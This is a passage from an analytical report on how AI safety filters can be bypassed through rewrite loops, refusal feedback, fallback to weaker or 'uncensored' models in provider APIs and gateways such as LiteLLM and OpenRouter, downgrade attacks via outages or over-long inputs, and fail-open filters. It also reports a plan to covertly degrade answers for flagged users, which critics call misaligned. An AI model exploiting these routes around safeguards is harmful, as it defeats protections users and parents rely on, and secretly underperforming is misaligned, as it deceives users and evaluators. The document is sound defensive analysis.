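A rewrite loop serves a request if any version passes, while back-translation serves it only if both versions pass. Because back-translation only adds a check, it can't increase the number of disallowed answers.

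The costs follow from the same rule. Let $a$ be the share of harmless requests that the model refuses at first, and $b$ the share of the remaining harmless requests whose inferred version it refuses. The total share of harmless requests refused is

$$a + (1-a)\,b.$$

With $a$ = 2% and $b$ = 3%, for example, false positives rise from 2% to 4.9%. Every answered request also needs three model calls instead of one, although an immediate refusal still needs only one. The service also has to hold back the first answer until the second verdict arrives, which rules out ordinary streaming.

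The method's protection depends on how often the inferred request reveals the purpose of the original. If the model wrongly answers 10% of disallowed requests, and then refuses the inferred version in 70% of those cases, the rate of wrong answers falls to 3%. A vague answer, or one that covers only a small part of a larger task, may lead to a harmless inferred request. The method also recognises refusals by matching patterns in the text, so an unusually worded refusal of the inferred request could count as an answer and let the original request through.

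Harmless answers keep their full quality because the user gets either the original answer or nothing. This is an advantage over paraphrasing every request, where even users the filter never blocks get answers to a reworded question.

### How much detail to give with a refusal

Honest users need to know why a request was blocked. Microsoft's sample error for a blocked prompt gives the severity level in each of the four filter categories and shows which caused the block. If a firm's product search fails, the firm can see that, say, the violence classifier was responsible and look for the product description that triggered it. If the prompt were refused without an explanation, the firm would have to guess the cause and might conclude that the service was broken.

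The same details make a search much shorter. Suppose a harmless request contains three phrases that each cause a refusal, and the rewriter has five alternatives for each phrase, of which one is acceptable. If the filter returns only "refused", the rewriter may have to try all $5^3 = 125$ combinations. If the filter identifies the phrases that still cause a refusal, the rewriter can work on all three at once and needs at most five attempts. A severity level also helps, because a drop from high to medium shows that a change brought the request closer to passing even though it is still blocked.

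A rewriter can use this information just as well to reword a disallowed request. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* that automatic rewording guided by feedback can defeat the filters on image generators.

The back-translation defence returns the same text for every refusal, so the reply contains nothing useful to an attacker. A user can't tell whether the original request or the inferred one caused the refusal. This is cheap and easy to build, but some users whose harmless requests are refused will reword them without knowing what to change, which adds refusals to the provider's records and makes honest accounts look more suspicious.

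A service can give different information to different recipients. It can show a person the general category and a way to appeal, and keep the severity levels in a log that the developer reads later. An automatic rewriter can receive only the category, or only the fact of the refusal. False positives then take longer to fix, but a person can still step in where the rewriter fails. None of this works without a limit on attempts, because a program can search for a version that passes even if it learns only whether each attempt was refused. In the example with three phrases, a program could easily make the 125 attempts that a person would find tedious.

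### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a finding about a reworded request, according to Kahn's *Fix this code* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had reported the finding, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

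People disagreed about whether the rewording was a bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon report, wrote on her blog that the model had done ordinary defensive work. Kahn reports her view that nobody could meaningfully close the gap, and that trying would only make the model less useful to people who defend software. Finding a flaw is part of repairing it, so the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. The test of what the user would have after reading the answer gives no clear result here, because the request was worded honestly and the answer was still useful for both purposes.

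Anthropic called it a borderline case. Its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests that fall within a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier model. Anthropic said the reported technique got through only requests within this margin. It found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but an open letter signed by about 100 security professionals also argued that other models could do similar work.

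Blocking a margin of requests around the dangerous ones is a sensible defence against rewrite loops in general. A loop stops at the first version that passes, which will often be only just outside the blocked area. With a wide margin, that version is more likely to be harmless. However, the margin also causes more false positives, which give people more reason to build rewrite loops.

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks wordings that nobody has tried yet. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

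## Passing a refused request to a less capable model

A service can also pass a refused request unchanged to a different model. Anthropic made this a standard part of its products in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. When Fable's classifiers block a request, one of the company's weaker Opus models usually answers it. Anthropic intended this fallback and has published an argument for why it is safe.

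Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions, Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Fallback lets Anthropic sell the model to the public while still answering some blocked requests with a less capable model.

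### From the classifier's verdict to the second answer

Classifiers check every request to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the check on Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request. If the probe flags something, a second model judges the input and output.

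For a program that uses Fable through Anthropic's API, the interface for developers, the procedure then has four steps:

1. The classifier declines the request, and the API records a category, such as cybersecurity or biology.
2. If the customer has turned on fallback, the API selects another model. In the default mode this is the model that Anthropic recommends for the category. A customer can instead list up to three models, which the API tries in order.
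3. The API runs the same request on that model, which has safety filters of its own.
4. The customer receives one response with the name of the model that answered. A marker at the point of the handover gives both models and the category.

Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers must enable it in each request. If an app user turns it off, the conversation pauses when a message is blocked, and the user can then edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

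On Anthropic's servers, only a classifier can start this procedure. If Fable itself declines to answer, no other model takes over. Customers can also run the fallback in their own software with a helper that Anthropic supplies, but the distinction was less clear there at launch. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal carry the same marker, and that the helper retries replies that carry it. By that description, the helper would also pass Fable's own refusals to another model.

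### Where each category goes

Which model receives a refused request depends on the category and on the model the user chose. The table combines Anthropic's help article for Fable with its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

| Category | From Fable 5 and 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
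| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Development of frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No such classifier |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Refusal stands on the API | Refusal stands | Refusal stands |

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, sends refused cybersecurity and biology requests to the same destinations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic doesn't publish the full default routing for each model, so a developer learns from the response where a request went.

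A refused request is not passed to another model if it tries to extract a model's internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. Anthropic tells developers to change such a prompt instead of retrying it. However, the help article for Fable still lists these attempts among the requests that may fall back to an Opus model, as they did at launch. Either the apps work differently from the API or the article is out of date. The stricter rule makes more sense, because the reasoning of a slightly weaker Claude model would also be useful to a competitor.

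### The argument from capability

Anthropic's argument depends on uplift, the help a model gives a malicious person beyond what other sources, such as search engines, already provide. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give significant uplift in biology and that Opus 5 can't help as much. It sets safeguards for each model and category according to what the model can do, so Opus may be allowed to answer a request that is too dangerous for Fable to answer.

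In biology, this produces two zones. Anthropic has long used classifiers to block a narrow core of questions related to biological weapons, even on weaker models. A much wider zone around that core is blocked only on the strongest models, because only they could add much to what a skilled person can already do. Fallback is meant to let a weaker model answer requests in the wider zone, while that model's own filters refuse the core.

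People who use Anthropic's models directly can already choose Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, so an automatic fallback to Opus 4.8 is convenient but gives them no new access. This argument is weaker for an application that offers only Fable, because the fallback gives its users access they didn't have.

Under this approach, the same request may be disallowed for Fable and allowed for Opus 4.8, so a tester measuring the bypass rate has to judge each answer by the rules for the model that wrote it.

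### Whether the weaker model is weak enough

There is good evidence of a capability gap in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic describes as weaker than Opus 5 in every area. In biology, the company says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to new discoveries.

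The name of a model is a poor guide to its strength, though. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 includes these scores:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Rediscovery of known software flaws | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Protein design | 85.1% | 82.6% | 79.1% |

Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 did better than the previous Mythos on all three tests. If Fable always fell back to the newest Opus, a request that Fable 5.1 blocked could go to a model just as capable in the relevant field. Anthropic avoids this by using older Opus models as fallbacks and by giving Opus 5.5 its own classifiers and fallbacks. The table has no scores for Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, the models that answer blocked requests, so it doesn't show how much weaker they are.

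A model with a lower score can still help. In the dispute over the Amazon finding, Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. On a task like that, a user who falls back to Opus 4.8 loses very little. If help this widely available isn't dangerous, as Anthropic could reply, then blocking the request on Fable 5 achieved little.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the classifiers prevented the model from making any progress on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The test blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The result is evidence about the classifiers, but a customer with fallback turned on would also have had any help Opus 4.8 could give.

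In biology, a weaker model may lose some dangerous abilities and keep others. The system card concludes, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. An older model is even less likely to replace those experts, but it may still know much of the basic material. For known weapons, the protection therefore comes mainly from its own filters rather than its lower capability.

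### Whether the weaker model refuses what it should

Fallback models answer some requests that the stronger model would have refused. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) quotes the same system card as saying that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks measures "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone for this reason.

This can happen because the classifier acts before Fable does. Suppose the classifier blocks a request that Fable would have refused anyway. The request then goes to an older model with different training, which may answer it. A stricter classifier can therefore make the whole system slightly more permissive for some requests.

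One remedy would be to ask the stronger model for a verdict as well, and to fall back to the less capable model only if the stronger one would have answered. The service would have to pay for an extra model call on every blocked request. It would also have to hide the stronger model's answer and use only the verdict.

The weaker model may also be easier for outsiders to mislead. According to paddo, most of the successful attacks in Anthropic's tests of coding and computer-use agents came through answers from a fallback model. The comparison is a little unfair to the older models, because the classifiers send them the requests that look most like attacks. But the argument that a less capable model can contribute less to harm doesn't cover how well it resists hostile instructions hidden in a web page or a file, where the user is the victim.

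Fable's classifiers also read web pages and files, so hostile material in them could in principle both trigger the switch to a weaker model and exploit it. This would be a downgrade attack, like those used against web browsers. Developers could remove an agent's riskier permissions after a switch, but this would interrupt legitimate security work, which triggers many of the switches.

### Requests that only look dangerous

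When the classifier flags a request by mistake, fallback still gives the user an answer, but a somewhat worse one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable was asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, a weaker model answered. Opus 4.8 can explain protein well, so little was lost. A chemist who designs medicines loses more, because the switch happens on the work that most needs a strong model. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research.

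Harmful and beneficial biology can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 at launch, and says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

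Fallback made this wide margin easier to accept. If every block had ended in a refusal, biology students and doctors would have got nothing from Fable, and Anthropic would have been under more pressure to loosen the classifier quickly. So a fallback can improve safety indirectly by making a strict filter tolerable, even though it adds a possible way around the filter.

At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is the company's own early figure, and it counts sessions, which may contain many requests. It doesn't measure how many of the blocked requests were harmless. It is also an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to the rate for security researchers, whom Anthropic tells to expect high fallback rates.

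Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. In August 2026, it reported that a new classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. In November, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two categories, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, since $0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 55\%$. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the drop in blocks doesn't confirm this, because a filter that missed more dangerous requests would also block less.

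### What the second model receives

A classifier may stop Fable partway through an answer. If the customer asked for the whole answer at once, the API drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts from the beginning. If the answer was streaming, the API keeps the text the user has already received, marks the break and lets the fallback model continue from there. The API passes the fallback model only the text of the answer, without Fable's reasoning or any unfinished tool calls.

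Continuing a streamed answer is smoother for the reader, but it weakens the argument from capability, which depends on the weaker model working alone. Opus 4.8 might not find the right approach to a hard problem but could finish the solution once Fable has laid out the approach. The size of this effect depends on how early the classifier intervenes. A tester could measure it by sending the same requests in both modes and comparing how useful the answers are. Dropping the unfinished text in both modes would be safer, but the reader would see the answer break off and start again.

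The API keeps a switched conversation on the fallback model for about an hour, but only for requests that have fallback turned on and only within the customer's organisation. Fable doesn't run on these later requests, so the fallback model's own filters have to cover every category, including those unrelated to the switch. For example, if a virology question moves a conversation from Fable to Opus 5 and the user then asks for help breaking into a server, Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers have to catch the second request.

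The apps behave similarly. The menu stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation, but the user can switch back to Fable at any time. If the original request is still in the conversation, Fable's classifiers may then block it again.

An agent may hand parts of its task to subagents, which make their own requests to the model. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the agent that receives a refusal moves to the fallback model, while the others continue on Fable. This limits the loss of quality in a harmless project, but it also means that blocking one part of a disallowed project leaves the other parts on the stronger model. The classifiers have to recognise each part separately.

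### When the fallback does not run

Anthropic's API has several rules for cases in which no second model answers:

| Situation | What the API returns |
|---|---|
| The customer has not turned on fallback | The refusal |
| The category has no recommended fallback, in default mode | The refusal |
| The fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit | The refusal, with the name of a model to try directly |
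| Every model on the customer's list declines | The last model's refusal |
| Fable itself is overloaded or has a server error | The error, with no fallback |

All of these fail closed, because a problem with the fallback never turns a refusal into an answer. Heavy demand therefore only makes the system less helpful. To keep their fallbacks working, customers need to reserve enough capacity on the second model for the refusals they expect.

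The rule for server errors also separates the handling of refusals from the handling of outages, unlike the general exception handlers described earlier. Nobody can send a request to the weaker model by overloading the stronger one. A developer who wants a backup for outages has to build it separately, and can then decide which checks it needs.

A customer who lists fallback models by name can choose only from the targets that Anthropic permits for the requested model. The API publishes these targets for each model. A new model can't serve as a fallback until someone at Anthropic has approved it, which follows the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults. The restriction applies to fallbacks that run on Anthropic's servers. A customer who writes the retry in its own code can send the refused request anywhere, including to another company's model.

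Anthropic's advice to developers describes a request without a fallback as "unprotected", meaning that the user isn't protected from an unhelpful refusal. Forgetting to turn on the fallback is a safe mistake in terms of harm, because if the model refuses, the user gets no answer.

### The dispute over silent degradation

Anthropic at first planned to treat requests that appeared to be aimed at developing frontier language models differently. On page 13 of the system card for Fable 5, it said it would subtly lower the quality of answers to these requests, without the user being able to see this. According to Understanding AI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile".

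The critics objected on practical as well as moral grounds. Academic researchers who study or compare models wouldn't know whether they had tested Fable or a deliberately weakened version of it. Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user is misaligned. If Anthropic was willing to do this in one category, customers also had less reason to trust its answers in others.

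Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it to find out what triggers it. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that requests in this category would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic (2026) recorded the new behaviour in a changelog added to the system card on 11 June.

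Anthropic's original reasoning was partly sound, because a rewrite loop depends on feedback about whether each attempt succeeded, and a slightly worse answer provides much less of it than a refusal. But a hidden switch harms honest users whom the classifier has flagged by mistake. They may rely on a faulty answer without knowing that it came from a less capable model, so they can't report the mistake. Outsiders also couldn't have checked the claim of very few false positives. A visible switch gives some information to people who probe the filter, but it lets wrongly flagged users object.

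The argument from capability is also harder to apply here. Anthropic describes the category as help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. The category therefore exists at least partly to protect the company's business, and a user has less reason to accept secret errors for that purpose than to prevent a biological attack.

How visible a switch is still depends on the product. Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the answer with the model's name. According to the launch guide, an API stream would contain no marker if a classifier blocked the request before any output, although the response would still name the model that answered. Anthropic has since changed this so that the marker comes first. Users of another company's application see only what that company chooses to display, so they may not know about a switch that the developer can see. A switch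 can also distort benchmark results if evaluators don't notice it.

### OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity requests

OpenAI has used a similar fallback in Codex, its coding tool. According to OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, its system for grading dangerous abilities. Automatic monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. The request logs showed which model had answered, and the command-line version of Codex displayed a notice.

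Some of this rerouting applied to whole accounts, so a wrongly flagged programmer would get a weaker model for all of their other work too. A developer could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies the user's identity. OpenAI planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases.

OpenAI's choice of GPT-5.2 suggests a simple rule of falling back to a model below the High threshold. But as each new release crosses that threshold, the fallback model becomes more outdated. Anthropic has the same problem with cybersecurity, where Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did in June. As the gap between the two models grows, the safety argument for falling back gets stronger, but customers lose more capability with each false positive.

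OpenAI treats API customers differently. As of November 2026, its *Cybersecurity checks* page covers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI grades as High, and GPT-6 Cyber, which it grades as Critical. If suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model, and requests then return an error. The page doesn't mention switching to a weaker model. It warns that these safeguards differ from those in Codex, so it doesn't settle whether Codex still reroutes requests.

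The restriction can affect a whole organisation, but if the organisation gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may restrict only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. This eases the problem with shared accounts described earlier. OpenAI also checks individual requests from organisations whose data it doesn't retain, perhaps because it has less history from which to spot a pattern.

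Returning an error blocks a disallowed request without giving it a second path on OpenAI's side. An honest user whose request is blocked also gets no answer, and the user or developer must decide what to do next. In an example OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, the notice on a flagged chat points to Trusted Access for Cyber and suggests rephrasing the request.

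## Fallback lists that developers set in gateways

When a provider returns only a refusal, the application's developer decides what happens next. Many developers decide in advance by giving a gateway a list of models to try in order. When a request fails, the gateway tries the next model, so the safety of the result depends on which events count as failures and which models are on the list.

### How a gateway sorts errors

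A gateway has to translate each provider's errors into a few common classes before it can apply a fallback list. LiteLLM models its classes on OpenAI's. A wrong password becomes a 401 error, a timeout becomes a 408 and an exceeded rate limit becomes a 429. Policy refusals and inputs that are too long for the model both get code 400, but they have separate classes so that developers can set a different fallback for each. If LiteLLM doesn't recognise an error, it reports a connection failure with code 500.

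Error translation is uneven across providers. LiteLLM's table marks eight of eleven error classes for Amazon's Bedrock and only one for IBM's watsonx. If the gateway failed to recognise a policy refusal, it would treat the refusal as a network fault and either try again or move to the next model on the fallback list.

OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models through one interface, uses a different code. According to its *Errors and Debugging*, a moderation flag or a block by a filter the customer has set up produces a 403 error. OpenRouter also returns a 403 when a customer has spent its budget, so it advises developers to read a more specific error type instead of relying on the number.

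### Which failures move a request to the next model

LiteLLM lets developers set three fallback lists, one for policy refusals, one for over-long inputs and one for everything else. A default list also applies when any model fails. A code change made this default list cover policy refusals too (LiteLLM, 2024). A developer who adds a default list only in case a model is misconfigured may therefore unintentionally create a fallback for policy refusals.

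LiteLLM's guide is less clear about the general fallback list, which it describes in one place as covering "all remaining errors" and in another as covering "all errors". If developers set no list for over-long inputs, those requests go to the general list. The guide gives no such rule for policy refusals, so developers have to test how the gateway handles those.

LiteLLM presents policy fallbacks as a feature. Its *Restrict Model Access* explains how a caller can look up each model's fallbacks, and suggests doing so to "Discover models with different content policies".

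OpenRouter uses a single list of fallback models, which the developer has to supply. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error can by default move a request to the next model on the list, including a moderation flag, an over-long input, a rate limit or an outage. Without a list, OpenRouter only switches between companies that host the same model. Infron AI's *Model Fallbacks* describes another gateway where any error can trigger a fallback by default.

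OpenRouter's documentation is inconsistent about whether a refusal returned as a successful reply can trigger a fallback. OpenRouter says in a guide to reliability that a bad response without an error doesn't trigger one. But it says in its error reference that a fallback can still run when a provider successfully returns a refusal, as long as no output has reached the user. The guide may be about apologies in ordinary text, while the reference may be about refusals that the provider has marked as refusals.

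OpenRouter also accepts the fallback setting from Anthropic's API but doesn't use Anthropic's fallback system. On OpenRouter, the setting also sends a request to the next model after an overload, which it doesn't do on Anthropic's servers, and the next model doesn't have to be on Anthropic's list of allowed targets. A developer who moves working code from one service to the other could easily miss these differences.

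A gateway can use a narrower trigger. In an example from Boomi's *Fallback policy*, the gateway switches models only when the status code is between 429 and 504. That range covers rate limits and most server failures, but not refusals that arrive with code 200, 400 or 403. Infron AI's example includes code 400 among its triggers, which Azure returns for a blocked prompt.

### The role-play model in the examples

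In June 2026, OpenRouter's example fallback list had Claude Sonnet first and MythoMax L2 13B second. MythoMax is a role-play model that the developer Gryphe made by merging earlier models. In January 2026, LiteLLM's documentation also used MythoMax, under the heading "Fallback to uncensored model if llm refuses to answer". The sample code searched the first model's reply for a refusal phrase and called MythoMax if it found one.

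LiteLLM describes MythoMax as "uncensored". Its creator, Gryphe, describes it as good at role-play and story-writing, and the model card doesn't mention safeguards. MythoMax may still refuse some requests, but a developer who adds it to a fallback list has no published claim about its refusals to rely on.

Other examples in the documentation use mainstream models. OpenRouter's reliability guide lists GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash as fallbacks for Claude, and LiteLLM's main example of a policy fallback goes from an Azure model to Claude Opus 5. Lists like these can also loosen a policy, because two companies rarely set exactly the same limits, but the difference is likely to be smaller.

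### A story app with two models

Suppose a publisher sells an app that writes bedtime stories for young children and promises parents that the stories will contain no graphic violence. Model A is a commercial model with strict filters. Model B is a community story-writing model with no published safeguards. The publisher tests the app with 1,000 requests, of which its policy allows 950 and forbids 50. The figures are invented.

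Model A serves 930 of the allowed requests and 2 of the forbidden ones. The 20 allowed requests it refuses are false positives, such as one for a story in which a wolf swallows a grandmother. Model B would serve 15 of those 20, but also 45 of the 50 forbidden requests, including the 2 that A serves.

If every error sends the request to B, the app serves the union of what the two models serve:

$$930 + 15 = 945 \text{ allowed}, \qquad 2 + 43 = 45 \text{ forbidden}.$$

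The bypass rate rises from 4% to 90%. The publisher gains 15 harmless stories and 43 violent ones.

The last model on the list determines the outcome of every request that all the others refuse. If the publisher added three strict models between A and B, the app would still serve at least the 45 forbidden requests that B accepts. Replacing B with a strict model would greatly reduce that number.

Advice about reliability can push developers to put a lenient model last. OpenRouter recommends ending the list with the most reliable model, the one the developer would trust to answer if all the others failed. If reliability means rarely returning an error, a model that never refuses seems reliable. Price doesn't discourage long lists, since OpenRouter says it generally charges only for the attempt that succeeds.

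### Reaching the lenient model without a refusal

The publisher could make A's refusals final and keep B only for outages. During an outage, though, every request goes straight to B, and A's filters never see it. The bypass rate is then 90% for as long as the outage lasts. If A is down 1% of the time, the average rate is

$$0.99 \times 4\% + 0.01 \times 90\% \approx 4.9\%.$$

This is close to A's own rate, so a monthly average would barely show the problem. A parent whose child used the app during the outage would still have good reason to complain.

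Rate limits can also trigger a switch to another model, and they can occur whenever traffic is heavy. Infron AI's gateway can switch models when a reply is slow, too. If users can cause one of these conditions, they can force a switch to the weaker model, as in downgrade attacks on web browsers.

An over-long input is easier to cause, because the user decides how much text to send. A parent might paste a whole novel and ask for a short version for a six-year-old. If the text is too long for A, both LiteLLM's general list and OpenRouter's default can send it to B. LiteLLM can also check the length before it contacts A, in which case A neither receives nor refuses the text.

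This route needs a lenient model that accepts longer inputs than the strict one. MythoMax accepts only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of English, according to Novita AI's *Mythomax L2 13B*, so an input too long for Claude would fail on MythoMax as well. In LiteLLM, a developer can block this route by setting a separate fallback list for over-long inputs. If every model on that list fails, LiteLLM returns an error instead of trying the general list.

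### Whether direct access makes the fallback harmless

Using a lenient model as a fallback may seem to add no danger if anyone can call that model directly. Anyone can download MythoMax, and the cheapest host charges $0.08 per million input tokens, according to OpenRouter's *MythoMax 13B*. People who want an answer from MythoMax don't have to wait for Claude to refuse. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's fallback to Opus models.

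The objection is correct for a developer who writes requests and sends them with their own key. For that person, a fallback list only saves a few lines of code.

The argument that users could call the fallback model directly is much weaker for people who use someone else's application. A child using a story app has no OpenRouter account, and an employee may have access only to models that the company has approved. LiteLLM's gateway used to run a fallback even if the caller had no permission to use the fallback model. It now checks the caller's permissions before each fallback and skips any model that the caller couldn't call directly. However, the gateway checks the key sent with the request, and an application often uses one key for all its users, so the story app publisher's key may have access to the fallback model even though the children using the app don't.

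The objection also fails when a product promises to leave out certain content. Parents choose the story app because it excludes violent stories, and they won't care that such stories are available elsewhere. The child may not have asked for one, since a lenient fallback model can write a violent story in response to a harmless request.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can complete harmful tasks by combining a capable model that refuses such requests with a weaker model that doesn't, even when neither is enough alone. A fallback can create a similar combination by accident, because the next model usually receives the conversation so far, including the first model's answers. When LiteLLM switches providers, it removes encrypted reasoning that the new model can't read, but for one of its request formats it keeps the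 readable summaries. The weaker model may therefore start from a plan that the stronger one wrote. People with access to both models could copy the text across by hand, but users of an application may have no other way to combine the models.

### Who is responsible

OpenRouter leaves model fallbacks off until the developer supplies a list, because it considers the choice of model "a decision only you can make". It is fair to leave that choice to developers, but OpenRouter itself decided that a moderation flag should trigger the same fallback as an outage, and its guide suggests "an unfiltered model" as the remedy for a moderation refusal. The company that runs a gateway is responsible for its defaults and advice, particularly when many customers will copy the sample code unchanged.

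The provider of the strict model has limited control over fallbacks. Its usage policy covers what customers do with its own service, and it normally can't see when another company's model answers a request it refused. It does see the disallowed requests, so a developer who sends every request to the strict model first could lose access because of a few users, even though another model gave the harmful answers.

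The maker of a downloadable model has even less control after release. A repackaged copy of MythoMax, Hugging Face's *MythoMax L2 13B GGUF*, comes with a note that Meta's licence for Llama 2 also applies, because Gryphe's model is based on Llama 2. The person who repackaged it had asked how the two licences fit together but received no official position. A licence can put legal duties on whoever runs the model, but it doesn't filter requests.

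Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the application's developer, who knows what users have been promised, who those users are and which models are on the list. The gateway company bears the next largest share, because its software handles both the refusal and the answer that follows.

### Remedies and what they cost

The safest default is to treat a policy refusal as final, though the story app would then lose the 15 harmless stories that B would have rescued. To do this in LiteLLM, a developer should leave both the policy list and the default list empty, then test whether refusals still reach the general list. The developer can also turn off every fallback for a request or a key, but the application then loses its protection against outages.

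OpenRouter's guide refers developers to Portkey, a competing gateway, if they want different rules for different status codes. Developers who stay with OpenRouter can leave out the model list and let OpenRouter switch between hosts of the same model. They can also write the fallback in their own code so that refusals don't trigger it. Rules based on status codes only work if refusals arrive with predictable codes, which is another reason to check how the gateway translates each provider's errors.

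Even when refusals are final, outages and over-long inputs can still trigger a fallback, so every model on every list should meet the application's policy. The developer can test each candidate with requests the application forbids before adding it. LiteLLM's permission check can then enforce the choice. If the publisher gives the app a key that works only with approved models, the gateway will skip any other model that someone later adds to a list. The check fails closed, so the gateway also skips the fallback if it can't look up the permissions. Limiting the lists to approved models makes them shorter, which means more downtime.

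The application can also check every answer itself, after the gateway has chosen a model. If $C$ is the set of requests whose answers pass this check, the app serves

$$(A_1 \cup A_2) \cap C.$$

Suppose the publisher's check stops 90% of forbidden stories and wrongly stops 2% of allowed ones. Suppose also that an approved backup model would serve 12 of the 20 allowed requests that A wrongly blocks, and would serve one more forbidden request than A does.

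| Setup | Allowed requests served (of 950) | Forbidden requests served (of 50) | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 930 | 2 | 4% |
| A, then B | 945 | 45 | 90% |
| A, then B, with the check | 926 | 4.5 | 9% |
| A, then the approved model | 942 | 3 | 6% |
| A, then the approved model, with the check | 923 | 0.3 | 0.6% |

With B as the backup, the check removes most of the violent stories, but the app serves fewer allowed requests than A alone and more than twice as many forbidden ones. The check is much more useful with a backup that already meets the policy.

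The safety check also has to run no matter which model answers. OpenAI can return separate moderation results for the input and the output along with a model's reply, and its sample code stops if either check reports an error. Those results come with a request to OpenAI, so an answer from another company's model needs a separate check. LiteLLM's *v1.74.9-stable* introduced checks that run only when the gateway uses particular models, so a check attached only to model A would not run when model B answers.

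A gateway from the software company MuleSoft can send requests and answers to Microsoft's content-safety service, but streamed answers pass through unmoderated. With that gateway, the publisher would have to turn off streaming or check the stories elsewhere.

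## Checks that fail, time out or are missing on one path

Safety filters can crash, respond too slowly or skip some kinds of traffic. When that happens, a disallowed request can get an answer on the first try, without being reworded or sent to a second model.

### When the filter is down

Azure OpenAI fails open when its content filter is down or can't finish in time. Microsoft documented this rule in October 2024 and still had it in its overview in April 2026.

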